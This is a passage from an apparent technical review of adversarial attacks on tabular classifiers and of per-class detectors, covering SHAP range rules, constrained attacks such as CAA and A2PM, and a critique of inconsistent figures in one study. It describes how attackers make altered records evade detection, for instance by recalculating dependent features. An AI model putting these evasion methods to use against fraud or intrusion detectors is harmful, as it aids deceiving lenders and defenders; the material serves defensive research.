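Maverick's speed-up over OC-score is large, though it would have been smaller if OC-score had used fewer reference records. Devos and colleagues found that using a tenth of the records barely affected detection and, on the forest cover table, cut the time by 97%. The same cut here would bring OC-score's times down to about 190 and 950 microseconds, which is still too slow. Maverick, however, takes between 21 and 199 minutes to train without a graphics processor.

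Maverick also drops the comparison with the predicted class. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani put the configurations of attack and benign messages in a single reference set and train one large autoencoder on all of it. As they restate it, OC-score also searches this pooled set, whereas the original searches only the predicted class. Maverick is therefore a global detector, so its accuracy is not evidence for class-conditional detection.

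If anything, it shows that some attacks are detectable from the leaves without the comparison. The pooled detector still has indirect information about the predicted class, because the leaves determine the prediction, and it can detect a combination of leaves that is uncommon in both classes. It is weaker in cases like the five-tree example, where an altered record gets the configuration of an approved application but is only one leaf away from a rejected one. These two datasets cannot show how common such cases are. Both detectors got nearly everything right, and the underlying classifiers were 100% accurate on unaltered messages, so the classes were unusually easy to separate, much easier than in loan data.

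Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also offer a proof that Maverick is mathematically equivalent to OC-score. It compares configurations by a clipped error, which counts any difference between two leaf numbers as at most 1. For whole numbers and N trees, their formula reduces to

clipped error = h / √N

This is the Hamming distance on another scale. The proof assumes, without proving it, that adversarial records lie further from the reference set than benign ones do, and concludes that their clipped error is also larger. The proof also does not cover the autoencoder, because it concerns the distance to the nearest reference record, while Maverick measures the distance to a reconstruction. The evidence that the two detectors agree comes from the experiment rather than the proof.

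Maverick uses separate models for a second task, which is to identify the type of attack that a flagged message belonged to before the attacker disguised it. Several small autoencoders, each trained on one type of attack, reconstruct the message, and Maverick chooses the type whose autoencoder has the lowest error. This was right 93.3% of the time for the Ford and 100% for the Genesis.

The result fits the idea behind per-class detection, that an altered record still resembles its original class. But the task may have been easy, because the attacker in the Genesis data changed only the contents of a message and not its identifier. One type of attack used a high-priority identifier, another targeted a specific one, and the third used random ones, so the identifier could have revealed much about the original class. With only two classes, as in the loan example, detecting that a record was altered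 to switch its class already identifies the original class.

### The range of SHAP values

OC-score records which leaves a record reaches but ignores how much each feature contributed to the result. A SHAP value measures that contribution: it is a number saying how much one feature pushed the classifier's output up or down for one record. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The SHAP value of feature i is the average change in v when i becomes known, taken over all orders in which the d features could be revealed:

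φᵢ(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. A record's SHAP values add up to the difference between the classifier's output for that record and the average output.

In the five-tree ensemble, no tree combines features, so a feature's SHAP value is its total contribution minus its average contribution. The average output over the four reference applications, used as the background, is +0.2, all of it from income. For the altered application, income contributes 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4, so its SHAP value is +1.2. The SHAP values for the bankruptcy and the ratio are −0.4 and −0.3. Adding all three SHAP values to the average output gives the application's total of +0.7.

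Itzhakev and colleagues use SHAP values to extend CSAD. For each class and each feature, they find the smallest and largest SHAP value among benign training records of that class. They flag a new record if at least one feature falls outside the range for the predicted class:

φᵢ(x) < min φᵢ or φᵢ(x) > max φᵢ, for some feature i

The approved reference applications have no bankruptcies, so their SHAP value for that feature is always +0.4. The altered application has a value of −0.4, so the rule flags it. If the ranges were pooled across approved and rejected applications, the range would run from −0.4 to +0.4, and the altered application would pass.

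Pooling can only widen a range, so the per-class rule flags every record that the pooled rule flags, whether adversarial or benign, and usually some more. Its detection rate therefore can't be lower, and a fair comparison also needs the false positive rates. Itzhakev and colleagues found that the per-class rule usually detected more.

Using the minimum and maximum makes the rule sensitive to single outliers. If one approved applicant among thousands had a past bankruptcy, the range would stretch to −0.4 and the altered application would pass on that feature. More training data can only widen the ranges, so the rule becomes more lenient as the table grows. Trimming a small share of the values at both extremes before setting the range would help.

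Small classes have the opposite problem. If a new benign record is exchangeable with the n records that set the ranges, its chance of falling outside on at least one of d features is at most

2d / (n + 1)

This limit is 2.5% for the roughly 5,936 training records of patients who died, with 74 features, and 56% for the about 408 hateful Twitter users, with 115 features. The actual rates should be much lower, because features are correlated and the SHAP values of tree ensembles often repeat. However, the classifier learned from the same records that set the ranges, so new records are not quite exchangeable with them, and a defender should measure the false positive rate on held-out records.

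The rule also checks each feature's SHAP value separately. A SHAP value can reflect interactions between features, but the rule misses unusual combinations of SHAP values that are each within range. One remedy is to train an autoencoder on the SHAP values of benign records, as *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) does for network traffic. A defender could train a separate autoencoder for each class.

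Detection from SHAP values began with images. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) trained a neural network to tell attacked images from normal ones by the SHAP values of a classifier's internal layers. Their detector needed attacked examples for training, while the range rule needs only benign records. *Extending XReason* (2025) is closer to the range rule because it describes each class of an XGBoost model by intervals for its most important features. However, it detects attacks by changing a record slightly and measuring how much the explanation changes.

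A record's explanation can change even when its predicted class does not. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked random forests and XGBoost models on four security datasets. Under one query-based attack, nearly all of XGBoost's predictions stayed the same, but its SHAP values shifted substantially. An unusual SHAP value may therefore reveal a failed attack, which might also interest a lender, but it does not show that the classifier's answer is wrong.

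## How do attacks keep a record's features consistent?

In the example with five trees, the applicant who overstated their income got past the detector by also changing the debt-to-income ratio to match. This is a feature-coherent attack, which keeps the altered record's features consistent with one another. Early attacks on tables only kept each value possible on its own, while later ones are also designed to preserve the relations between features. A per-class detector's success against feature-coherent attacks depends on which records they imitate.

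### Four requirements

An altered loan application must meet four requirements to pass as genuine. Each row of the table describes an application that fails one of them.

| Requirement | Application that fails it |
|---|---|
| Valid values | The income is −5,000 dollars, or the loan purpose is number 2.5 |
| Untouched immutable features | The form lists no bankruptcy, but the credit bureau reports one |
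| Preserved dependencies | The income is 60,000 dollars a year, debt payments are 1,300 dollars a month and the ratio is 30% |
| Plausibility for the class the attacker wants | The ratio is a correct 26%, but the applicant has a past bankruptcy and hardly any approved applicants do |

A lender that knows the rules can check the first three without statistics. The fourth depends on what approved applications usually look like, which a per-class detector learns.

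Dyrmishi and colleagues group the first three under "feasibility". Their plausibility criterion is whether a record looks realistic within the data in general, not within one class.

### Making image attacks produce valid values

The boundary attack and HopSkipJump are query-based attacks that researchers first tested on images. The boundary attack starts with a heavily altered record and moves it back towards the original in small random steps. HopSkipJump also moves back towards the original, but it uses a batch of queries to estimate which way the boundary between the classes faces, then takes a larger step.

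Image attacks applied to tabular data can produce invalid values, such as a count of 0.4 bankruptcies or a loan purpose halfway between two categories. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) describes how to adapt these attacks to fraud detection. In that paper, an attack's imperceptibility depends on the number and size of its changes to important fields, such as those that human operators check most often.

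Itzhakev and colleagues adapted both attacks to tabular data. They limited each feature's values using statistics of the data, restricted binary features to 0 and 1 and categorical features to their category codes, and had a domain expert decide which features the attacks could change. These limits apply to one feature at a time, so an application whose debt-to-income ratio doesn't match its listed debt and income would satisfy all of them.

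An attacker who wants a particular class can start either attack from a genuine record of that class. This starting record is quite plausible for the predicted class, but both attacks are designed to move it closer to the original, and each step in that direction tends to make it less plausible.

### Staying close in a compressed space

Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, proposed a definition of consistency that covers combinations of values. An altered record x′ with true class y is consistent if

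P(x′ | y) > ε

for some small threshold ε. A record with 2.5 children fails because one value is impossible, and a record with a year of birth after the year of death fails because two values contradict each other. Mathov and colleagues point out that a record can be likely given one label and anomalous given another. The label in their definition is the true one, so the definition asks for consistency with the original class.

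This probability is hard to compute, so their attack uses a substitute. A neural network f, called an embedding, compresses each record into a short list of numbers (4 for a table of home loans with 52 features). The attack then looks for an x′ that minimises

L_adv(x′) + ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂

The first term falls as the attacker's substitute classifier becomes more wrong about x′. The second is the distance between the compressed versions of the two records.

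Itzhakev and colleagues use nearly the same loss in their transfer attacks, with the negative of the classifier's cross-entropy as the first term. If a change lowers the substitute's probability for the true class from 0.9 to 0.1, this term falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, so the change lowers the loss only if it moves the compressed record by less than 2.2.

Mathov and colleagues trained the embedding to place records of the same class close together and records of different classes far apart, so a record that stays close to the original in this space also tends to stay close to the original class. This training does little to make the embedding reflect contradictions that don't help separate the classes. If the debt-to-income ratio matters little for approval, applications with correct and incorrect ratios may have almost identical embeddings.

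On the home loan table, the attack fooled the substitute classifier in 98.2% of cases and changed only 2.3 features on average. Neither figure measures whether the altered records were coherent. The attack keeps each value possible on its own, but Mathov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the values are possible together. They list preserving correlations better, and finding ways to measure this, as future work.

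Their data preparation also made the task easier. They kept only one feature from each group with correlations above 0.95 or below −0.95, which removed the strongest linear dependencies before the attack. Itzhakev and colleagues did the same with a limit of 0.9. A lender's real application form would still contain the dropped features.

The transfer attacks of Itzhakev and colleagues also include a step for correlated features. In each round, the attack selects two features, adds a third that correlates with them, and changes all three together. For example, it could raise the requested loan amount along with the stated income. But it selects the changes that lower the loss most, without requiring the features to keep their usual relation. It finds the third feature by Pearson correlation, which can miss relations that are curved or that hold only for some applicants.

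### Recalculating dependent features

If the attacker knows the formula for a dependent feature, they can recalculate it after every change. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe an attack (CAA) that does this. It represents a table's rules as four types of constraint: which features are immutable, the bounds of each feature, its type, and numerical relations between features. For a rule such as "ratio = debts / income", a repair step sets the ratio to the value that the other features imply. Rules that are not equations, such as one amount never exceeding another, enter the attack's objective as penalties:

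classification error − Σ penalty(x′, ω)

The sum runs over all constraints ω. Each penalty is zero if x′ satisfies the constraint, and otherwise measures how far x′ is from satisfying it.

CAA first runs a fast attack that follows the gradient of this objective. For records where that fails, it runs a slower genetic search that optimizes for fooling the classifier, keeping the change small and satisfying the constraints at the same time.

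Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five neural networks trained on Lending Club loans, attacking only loans that the lender should have rejected. An earlier gradient attack from the same group left accuracy on these loans unchanged, at 66% to 70%. The new gradient attack reduced it to between 0.2% and 55.5%, and the full CAA reduced it to between 0.0% and 53.6%. The repair step probably contributed to the larger drop, but the new attack also chooses its step sizes and starting points differently.

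Tree ensembles are vulnerable too. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran CAA on the same loans and reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 67.9% to 10.3% and a random forest's from 64.6% to 27.5%.

These results are stronger than those of Mathov and colleagues, because Simonetto and colleagues count any record that violates a constraint as a failed attack. CAA's successful attacks therefore meet the first three requirements, as far as the constraints cover them. But the constraints are the same for approved and rejected loans, and the attack has no term for the fourth requirement.

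Somebody also has to write the constraints, and a table of botnet traffic in the same study has 360 of them. CaFA, another attack, finds constraints in the data automatically, but Djilani and colleagues could not use it because their tables had too many.

### When the formula is unknown

The attacker often knows that a feature depends on others but not how. In the method of Itzhakev and colleagues, the attacker uses benign records to train a regression model for each dependent feature that predicts it from all the other features. After altering a record, the attacker gives its new values to the model and replaces the dependent feature with the prediction.

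They used this step only for the intensive-care table, on four features. Two are codes for the affected body system and the diagnosis, which belong to a clinical scoring system called APACHE. The other two are the highest and lowest mean blood pressure from an invasive measurement on the first day. (Elsewhere they count five dependent features in this table. The fifth may be body mass index, which has a known formula.)

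The step suits blood pressure better than the two codes. Regression models tend to predict averages, and the average of two diagnosis codes can be the code for an unrelated diagnosis. A model that chooses among the existing codes would avoid this.

The regression models are also fit to all classes together, without the class as an input. Suppose that among otherwise similar applicants, the average debt-to-income ratio is 20% for those approved and 34% for those rejected. With equal numbers of each, the model predicts 27%, which fits the data as a whole but may be unusual for either class. The problem is smaller in practice because other features often reveal the class.

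A more basic limitation is that the step assumes dependent features do not depend on each other. Suppose the applicant could edit both debt payments and the ratio, and the attack treated both as dependent. The stated income of 60,000 dollars is 5,000 a month, the payments are 1,300 and the ratio is 30%. Recalculating the ratio from the payments gives 26%, and recalculating the payments from the ratio gives 1,500. If the attack makes both changes at once, the record is still inconsistent, because 1,500 is 30% of 5,000, not 26%. A second round restores 1,300 and 30%, so repeating the step never makes the record consistent.

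Changing the features one at a time avoids the loop here, but depending on the order, the result is either 1,300 and 26% or 1,500 and 30%. With learned models instead of exact formulas, even this may leave small contradictions. Itzhakev and colleagues leave circular dependencies as an open problem. Their own features may already include a circular dependency, because the highest blood pressure can't be below the lowest, and the model for each uses the other as an input.

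### Patterns for each class

A2PM, an attack on network intrusion detectors, does take the class into account. Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, distinguish constraints of the domain, which any network connection must satisfy, from constraints specific to a class, such as one type of cyberattack. A2PM learns separate patterns of change for each class:

- An interval pattern records the smallest and largest value of a numeric feature in the class. It then raises or lowers the feature by 10% to 30% of that range, without leaving the range.
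- A combination pattern records which categories occur together in the class. It replaces one recorded combination with another and can keep chosen features, such as the communication protocol, fixed.

A2PM and a per-class detector both use class-specific patterns, but A2PM applies those of the record's original class, while the detector compares the record with its predicted class. For loans, A2PM would keep an altered application within the ranges and combinations of values found in applications that deserved rejection. If the model approves it, a detector fitted to approved applications could still flag it.

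For cyberattacks, it makes sense to keep a record consistent with its original class, because an attacker gains nothing from a disguise that stops the attack from doing damage. Vitorino (2023) makes this point in *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* by distinguishing a successful adversarial attack from a successful cyberattack. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) likewise applies A2PM only to malicious records.

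A2PM was effective against ordinary classifiers. On traffic from a company network, a neural network and a random forest both recognised over 99% of malicious connections before the attack. One round of changes meant to get these connections classified as benign lowered that rate by about 15 percentage points for the neural network and 33 for the random forest, and further rounds left both with very low accuracy. On traffic from internet-connected devices, the random forest still recognised about 86% of malicious connections after the last round.

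The evidence that the altered connections were realistic is weaker. Vitorino and colleagues examine one randomly chosen connection from a Slowloris attack, which overloads a web server by holding many connections open. Two attacks designed for images gave the connection contradictory flags, and one of them also assigned it to two ports at once. A2PM avoided both errors, and Vitorino and colleagues judged its version realistic, but the numbers in that version are inconsistent with each other.

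| | Original | After A2PM |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 109.0 seconds | 119.0 seconds |
| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 |
| Average gap between packets | 13.6 seconds | 19.4 seconds |
| Packets implied by duration and rate | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Packets implied by duration and gap | 9.0 | 7.1 |

The interval pattern causes this contradiction because it changes each number separately. Vitorino and colleagues designed it for uncorrelated features but applied it to all numeric features.

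### Attacking a compressed record

The on-manifold attack of He and colleagues alters a compressed version of a record and then rebuilds the record from it. The attack uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that places similar records close together in the compressed space. It searches for a change δ to the compressed record z that fools the classifier while keeping ‖δ‖² small.

To measure how normal the result looks, He and colleagues compute the Mahalanobis distance of z + δ from the compressed training records. An altered record counts as an outlier if this distance exceeds a threshold. They then define

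in-distribution success rate = success rate × (1 − outlier rate)

The table compares the VAE attack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an image attack that shifts all features in a single step. The classifier is a standard neural network.

| Data | FGSM: success | FGSM: outliers | FGSM: in-distribution success | VAE: success | VAE: outliers | VAE: in-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
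| Census incomes | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing sites | 94.6% | 100% | 0% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German credit | 98.7% | 78.0% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| Pen-drawn digits | 77.0% | 0% | 77.0% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| Forest cover | 92.4% | 100% | 0% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 56.7% |

The VAE attack has the higher in-distribution success rate on every table except German credit, the one closest to the loan example. German credit has only 1,000 records, too few to train the VAE well, and the VAE rebuilt only 74% of the table's categories correctly.

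The measure multiplies the two rates, which is accurate only if successful attacks are outliers as often as failed ones. Without this assumption, the true share for the VAE attack on census incomes could be anywhere from 34.5% to 51.0%.

The threshold may also be too lenient. The published formula compares the distance with a chi-squared threshold that should apply to the squared distance. For a compressed record of eight numbers, this sets the distance limit at 15.5 instead of 3.9. The formula could be a misprint, but FGSM's outlier rates of 0% on two tables suggest it isn't, since the correct threshold should flag about 5% of even benign records.

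The main problem for per-class detection is still that the measure uses one mean and one covariance matrix for all classes. For the two bell curves centred at 0 and 4, the overall mean is 2 and the overall variance is 5. A record at 2 therefore has a distance of zero and counts as perfectly normal, although it is two standard deviations from the centre of either class. A typical class 1 record at 4 has a distance of 0.89 and counts as slightly less normal.

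He et al. considered giving their VAE the class as an input but decided against it, because any misclassification counted as a success. But with two classes, the only wrong class is the other one, so they could have had the VAE generate records resembling that class. Their VAE also rebuilds the whole record, so it can change features that should stay fixed, such as a past bankruptcy. On census income data, the attack altered an average of 4.7 of the 12 features.

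### Consistent with which class?

An altered record x′ is coherent with its original class y if p(x′|y) is high, and with its predicted class ŷ if p(x′|ŷ) is high. The attacked record at 0.5 in the bell-curve example is highly consistent by the standard of Mathov and colleagues, yet the per-class test flags it easily.

None of the attacks described above directly aims for a high p(x′|ŷ). Most keep the record close to the original, so it usually still resembles the original class. CAA's constraints and the regression step add relations that hold across all classes. These attacks can still satisfy a per-class detector by chance, particularly if the classes overlap.

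Earlier work had already pursued the second goal, however. Mathov and colleagues mention a 2013 attack whose objective included a kernel density, which rewarded resemblance to the class the attacker wanted. Nobody had evaluated that attack on tables with mixed types of features, though. Van Looveren and Klaise's search for explanations also pulled records towards real examples of the new class.

Immutable features limit how far an attacker can go in this direction. If u stands for a record's immutable features and v for the rest, then

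p(u, v | approve) = p(u | approve) × p(v | u, approve)

The applicant can raise only the second factor, by imitating the few people who got a loan despite a past bankruptcy. If one approved applicant in 200 has a past bankruptcy, the first factor stays low whatever income the applicant enters.

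## Does comparing with the predicted class raise detection?

Itzhakev and colleagues (*Applied Soft Computing*, January 2026) ran the most direct test. They tried two versions of one detection rule on the same kinds of adversarial record. One uses benign records of all classes, and the other only those of the predicted class. The per-class version usually flagged more adversarial records. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the class comparison, because the paper gives no false positive rates for the rule and some of its figures contradict each other.

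### The experiment

Two of the three tables are public. The third, on video transmissions, belongs to RADCOM, a company that monitors service quality for telecom operators.

| | Twitter users | Intensive-care patients | Video transmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 4,971 | 83,978 | 54,825 |
| Smaller class | Hateful, 544 (11%) | Died, 7,915 (9%) | High resolution, 10,000 (18%) |
| Features | 115 | 74 | 23 |
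| Editable features | 109 | 45 | 9 |
| Accuracy of the classifiers | 88–92% | 77–80% | 98–99% |
| Records attacked | 182 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On each table they trained four tree ensembles, a random forest and three that build their trees in sequence (XGBoost, LightGBM and gradient boosting). They attacked each ensemble in seven ways. Two of the attacks, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, were query-based. The other five were transfer attacks that used a neural network as the substitute and differed only in how they chose the features to change. One chose features at random, and each of the other four chose the features that mattered most to a different tree ensemble that the attacker had trained.

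Half of the attacked records came from each class, so the 182 Twitter users included 91 hateful users and 91 others. All the attacked records were test records that both the target classifier and the substitute had classified correctly. This requirement excluded 15% of the Twitter test records, 31% of the intensive-care records and 9% of the video records. The excluded records probably look most like the other class. A per-class detector has the most trouble with such records, so excluding them is likely to favour it.

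Itzhakev and colleagues scored only the attacks that succeeded, and the number of successes varied widely. On the Twitter and intensive-care tables, the query-based attacks fooled the classifiers at least 98% of the time. The transfer attack with random features fooled the Twitter random forest on only 5 of 182 records, so one record moves that detection rate by 20 percentage points. On the video table, all five transfer attacks fooled the random forest on exactly half of the records. This suggests that they succeeded for one class and failed for the other. If so, those results test the range of only one predicted class.

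### The 84 comparisons

The SHAP rule flags a record if at least one feature's SHAP value falls outside the benign range. For this comparison, the range is computed either from all classes pooled or from the predicted class alone. Three tables, four classifiers and seven attacks give 84 pairs of detection rates, some of which are shown below.

| Table | Classifier | Attack | Pooled | Per-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
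| Video | Random forest | HopSkipJump | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Video | Random forest | Boundary | 0.0% | 66.6% |
| Twitter | XGBoost | HopSkipJump | 6.6% | 67.6% |
| Twitter | LightGBM | Boundary | 8.6% | 58.2% |
| Intensive care | Gradient boosting | Boundary | 8.4% | 29.0% |
| Intensive care | LightGBM | Boundary | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Twitter | Gradient boosting | Transfer, LightGBM's features | 100.0% | 81.2% |
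| Video | Random forest | Transfer, gradient boosting's features | 17.0% | 0.0% |

The per-class rate is higher in 69 of the 84 pairs, equal in 6 and lower in 9, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the table.

| | Per-class higher | Equal | Per-class lower | Median gain (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 26 | 0 | 2 | 26 | −18.8 to +61.0 |
| Intensive care | 25 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 to +20.6 |
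| Video | 18 | 3 | 7 | 0.3 | −17.0 to +87.6 |

The per-class detection rate is often more than double the pooled rate, as Itzhakev and colleagues emphasise, but on the intensive-care table this is often a rise from 1% to 4%. In 22 of that table's 28 pairs, the per-class rule caught less than 7% of the adversarial records.

The gains on the video table are just as uneven. Four pairs, all against the random forest, gained more than 65 points, and no other pair gained more than 8.7. A defender who tested only LightGBM on that table would have concluded that comparing with the predicted class makes no difference.

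The pattern across tables does not fit the theory very well either. In the bell-curve example, the gain grows with the distance between the classes. The small gains on intensive-care data are consistent with this, since classifiers that are right 77% to 80% of the time suggest a lot of overlap. But the video classifiers are right 98% to 99% of the time, so the video table should have the largest typical gain, and it has the smallest. The typical gain is largest on the table with by far the fewest records. Ranges taken from few records are narrow, which alone makes a rule flag more.

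### Figures that cannot all be right

The per-class rule flags fewer records than the pooled rule in 9 of the 84 pairs. This should never happen, because pooling can only widen a range.

The differences are too large to be rounding errors. The transfer attack with LightGBM's features fooled the Twitter gradient-boosting classifier on 80 records. The pooled rule flagged all 80 and the per-class rule flagged 65, so 15 records would have to lie outside the pooled range but inside the per-class range, which is a narrower part of it. For the video random forest, the same would have to be true of about 85 records under one attack and 69 under another. Itzhakev and colleagues do not explain the reversals in the text or in their appendix of statistical tests.

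One possible cause is that the two rates come from different sets of records, and the Twitter figures support this. Any detection rate for the five successful records mentioned above has to be a multiple of 20%, which fits the per-class rate of 100% but not the pooled rate of 62.6%. Likewise, 8.6% cannot be a share of the 182 records that fooled LightGBM under the boundary attack, because 15 records would be 8.2% and 16 would be 8.8%.

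The same check can be applied to all 24 pairs of Twitter rates from the boundary attack and the five transfer attacks. Every per-class rate could be a whole number of records divided by the number of successful records, but 16 of the 24 pooled rates could not. So the pooled rates apparently come from other records, or from averaging that was not applied to the per-class rates. Either way, the difference between the two columns does not isolate what the predicted class adds.

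A discrepancy with an earlier version of the preprint is another reason for caution. The earlier version describes the pooled rule, with a range taken over the whole benign dataset, and reports a detection rate of 83.9% for the boundary attack on the intensive-care gradient-boosting classifier. In the later version, the rate for the same combination is 8.4% with the pooled rule and 29.0% with the per-class rule. Whatever changed between the versions affected this rate more than the choice of rule did.

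### What the significance tests add

Itzhakev and colleagues compared the two rules with exact McNemar tests, which use only the records on which the rules disagree. Let b be the number of records that only the per-class rule flags, and c the number that only the pooled rule flags. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split between heads and tails at least as unevenly as b and c.

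With nested ranges, c is always zero, and the p-value is simply

p = 2^(1−b)

Eleven extra flags are enough for a p-value below 0.001, before the correction for multiple tests that Itzhakev and colleagues also applied. A tiny p-value therefore shows that the per-class ranges are narrower, which was already known, and it would be just as small if the extra flags had nothing to do with the attack.

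They also counted how many features in each record had out-of-range SHAP values and compared the counts with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. Narrower ranges can't lower this count either, so these tests have the same weakness.

The published p-values do not match the detection rates. For the boundary attack on the intensive-care random forest, the rates are 0.0% and 0.1% of about 990 records, a difference of one record. The p-value should be 1, but the appendix gives 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴, which would require the two methods to disagree on at least 180 records. For the same attack on the video random forest, the rates of 0.0% and 66.6% imply 439 more flagged records and a p-value of about 10⁻¹³², but the appendix gives 0.055 and marks the difference as not significant.

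The effect sizes have a similar problem. Itzhakev and colleagues report values of Cohen's g around 1.0 and call them large. As usually defined, g cannot exceed 0.5, so they presumably divided b − c by b + c. A value of 1.0 then means that every disagreement went the same way. Nested ranges would produce that result, but the video table has seven reversals, which are incompatible with it.

The paper summarises the tests as significant across all datasets, with p-values below 0.001, but its appendix has exceptions. These include the random-feature transfer attack on the Twitter table, where the difference was not significant for any of the four classifiers.

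### The missing false positive rate

Itzhakev and colleagues report how many benign records each of their autoencoders and isolation forests flags, but not how many either version of the SHAP rule flags. The comparison between the two versions therefore involves unknown and almost certainly different false positive rates.

We can estimate how much the narrower ranges contribute on their own. If n records set the ranges for d features and SHAP values never repeat, the expected number of out-of-range features in a benign record is 2d / (n + 1), which is also the earlier limit on its chance of being flagged.

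| Ranges set by | n | Expected features out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Twitter users | 408 | 0.56 |
| Other Twitter users | 3,320 | 0.07 |
| All Twitter users | 3,728 | 0.06 |

Splitting the records by class therefore raises the expected number of out-of-range features for hateful users about ninefold. Averaged over all benign records, the increase depends only on the number of classes. Class c contains a share n_c/n of the records, and each of those records has about 2d/n_c features out of range, so every class contributes about 2d/n to the average. With k classes the average is about k × 2d/n, which is k times the pooled figure.

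However, the attacked records are split evenly between the classes, which is not the typical mix. If the attack works equally well in both directions, about half of the successful ones will be predicted "hateful", and records with that prediction are compared with the narrowest ranges.

If we assume, for illustration, that features go out of range independently, we can convert the expected numbers into detection rates. The per-class rule would flag 43% of unaltered records of hateful users and 7% of those of other users, while the pooled rule would flag 6% of the two groups combined. In an even mix of the two groups, the per-class rule would flag 25%. Unaltered records would therefore show a gain of 19 points, compared with the median gain of 26 points for adversarial records on the Twitter table.

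The true figure is probably much lower, since real features are correlated and SHAP values repeat. But finding out how much lower would require measuring it, and this problem is worst in the table with the largest typical gains.

Narrow ranges cannot explain the largest gains on the other two tables, which are 20 points on the intensive-care table and 66 to 88 points on the video table. Correctly classified benign records fall out of range at most 2.5% of the time for patients who died and 0.6% for high-resolution videos. Comparing with the predicted class is a plausible explanation for the gains. The video random forest would be the best evidence for it, but the same set of results also contains two of the worst reversals and a p-value that contradicts its detection rate.

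Two more measurements would settle much of this question. One is to run both rules on held-out benign records and trim the pooled ranges until both rules flag the same share of them. The other is to set ranges from 408 Twitter users drawn at random from both classes. If those ranges caught nearly as many adversarial records as the ranges of hateful users, the gain would come from the sample size and not from the class.

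### No comparison on the features themselves

The argument for per-class detection is about the features themselves, which CSAD's isolation forests and autoencoders score directly. Itzhakev and colleagues report results only for per-class versions of these two detectors. They did not fit a single isolation forest or autoencoder to all benign records and test it on the same attacks, so their experiment does not show whether splitting by class improves either detector.

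This comparison would have been much cleaner, and easy to make, because they had already matched the false positive rates of the isolation forests to those of the autoencoders and could have matched a global detector in the same way. They expect the advantage of class-specific thresholds to carry over to other defences, and it may well do so. Wang and colleagues did find a gap between a GAN that used classes and one that didn't in their image experiments, but this evidence has the same weakness, since the two networks differed in more than the use of the class.

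### When removing the classes changes nothing

Lee and colleagues detected anomalous images by measuring the Mahalanobis distance from each image to the closest class centre in a classifier's hidden layers. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested whether the method worked well because of the class centres. They fitted a single Gaussian distribution to the images of all classes and measured the distance from its centre instead.

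The main test was to distinguish photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The area under the ROC curve was 0.9392 both with and without class centres.

They then looked for the information the detector was using. They split the 512 directions of the last hidden layer into the 9 in which benign images vary most and the remaining 503. A simple classifier that used only the first 9 was right 94.1% of the time, as good as with all 512. With only the other 503, it was right 20.5% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. Detection, however, worked better with the 503 directions, which gave an area of 0.9405, slightly better than the full set. The first 9 gave 0.8809.

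The detector thus relied on directions that contain little information about the class. Benign images hardly vary along these directions, so any unusual variation stands out. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that attacked images, like foreign ones, vary more than benign images there.

The classes did matter in some of their other tests. On kinds of image for which they had not tuned the detector, a CIFAR-10 network scored 0.965 with class centres and 0.929 without them on one collection, and 0.984 and 0.930 on another. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the version without classes scored 0.02 to 0.03 higher.

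These results show that a detector built from class statistics can succeed for reasons unrelated to the class, and that checking for this requires removing the classes. They do not refute the case for per-class detectors, because the method of Lee and colleagues uses the closest class instead of the predicted one, which makes it similar to a global detector with several centres.

Later work on images has not settled on one version. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) describes a method from 2021, called relative Mahalanobis distance, that uses both kinds of distance and subtracts one from the other:

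relative distance = d²(x, c) − d²(x, all classes)

If the Gaussian distributions fit the data, this difference isolates the agreement term of the earlier formula, so the global term can no longer mask it.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared the class-based, classless and relative distances across many image models. The relative distance beat the class-based one in most settings, but none of the three was reliably best, and the same detector could work well on one model and fail on another. How well the relative distance worked depended mostly on how compact the classes were, while the classless distance's performance depended on the overall shape of the data. If this carries over to tabular data, the gain from class information will vary from one dataset to the next, as it did for Itzhakev and colleagues.

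The relative distance also uses the best-fitting class by default. The attacked record, at 0.5, has a relative distance of −0.2 from class 0 and +11.8 from class 1, its predicted class. A typical class 1 record, at 4, has a relative distance of −0.8 from class 1. A detector that uses the smallest value therefore scores the attacked record at −0.2, close to the typical record's −0.8, while one that uses the predicted class scores it at +11.8.

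*MahaVar* (2026) argues for using all the class distances. An ordinary image is close to one class centre and far from the rest, and using the contrast between these distances as well as the smallest distance improves the detection of foreign images. With two classes, the variance of the two squared distances is a quarter of the square of their difference. It is 36 for the attacked record at 0.5 and would be zero for a record halfway between the classes. But the variance does not depend on the classifier's label, so it is also 36 for a genuine class 0 record at 0.5.

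## How many feature-coherent attacks do per-class detectors catch?

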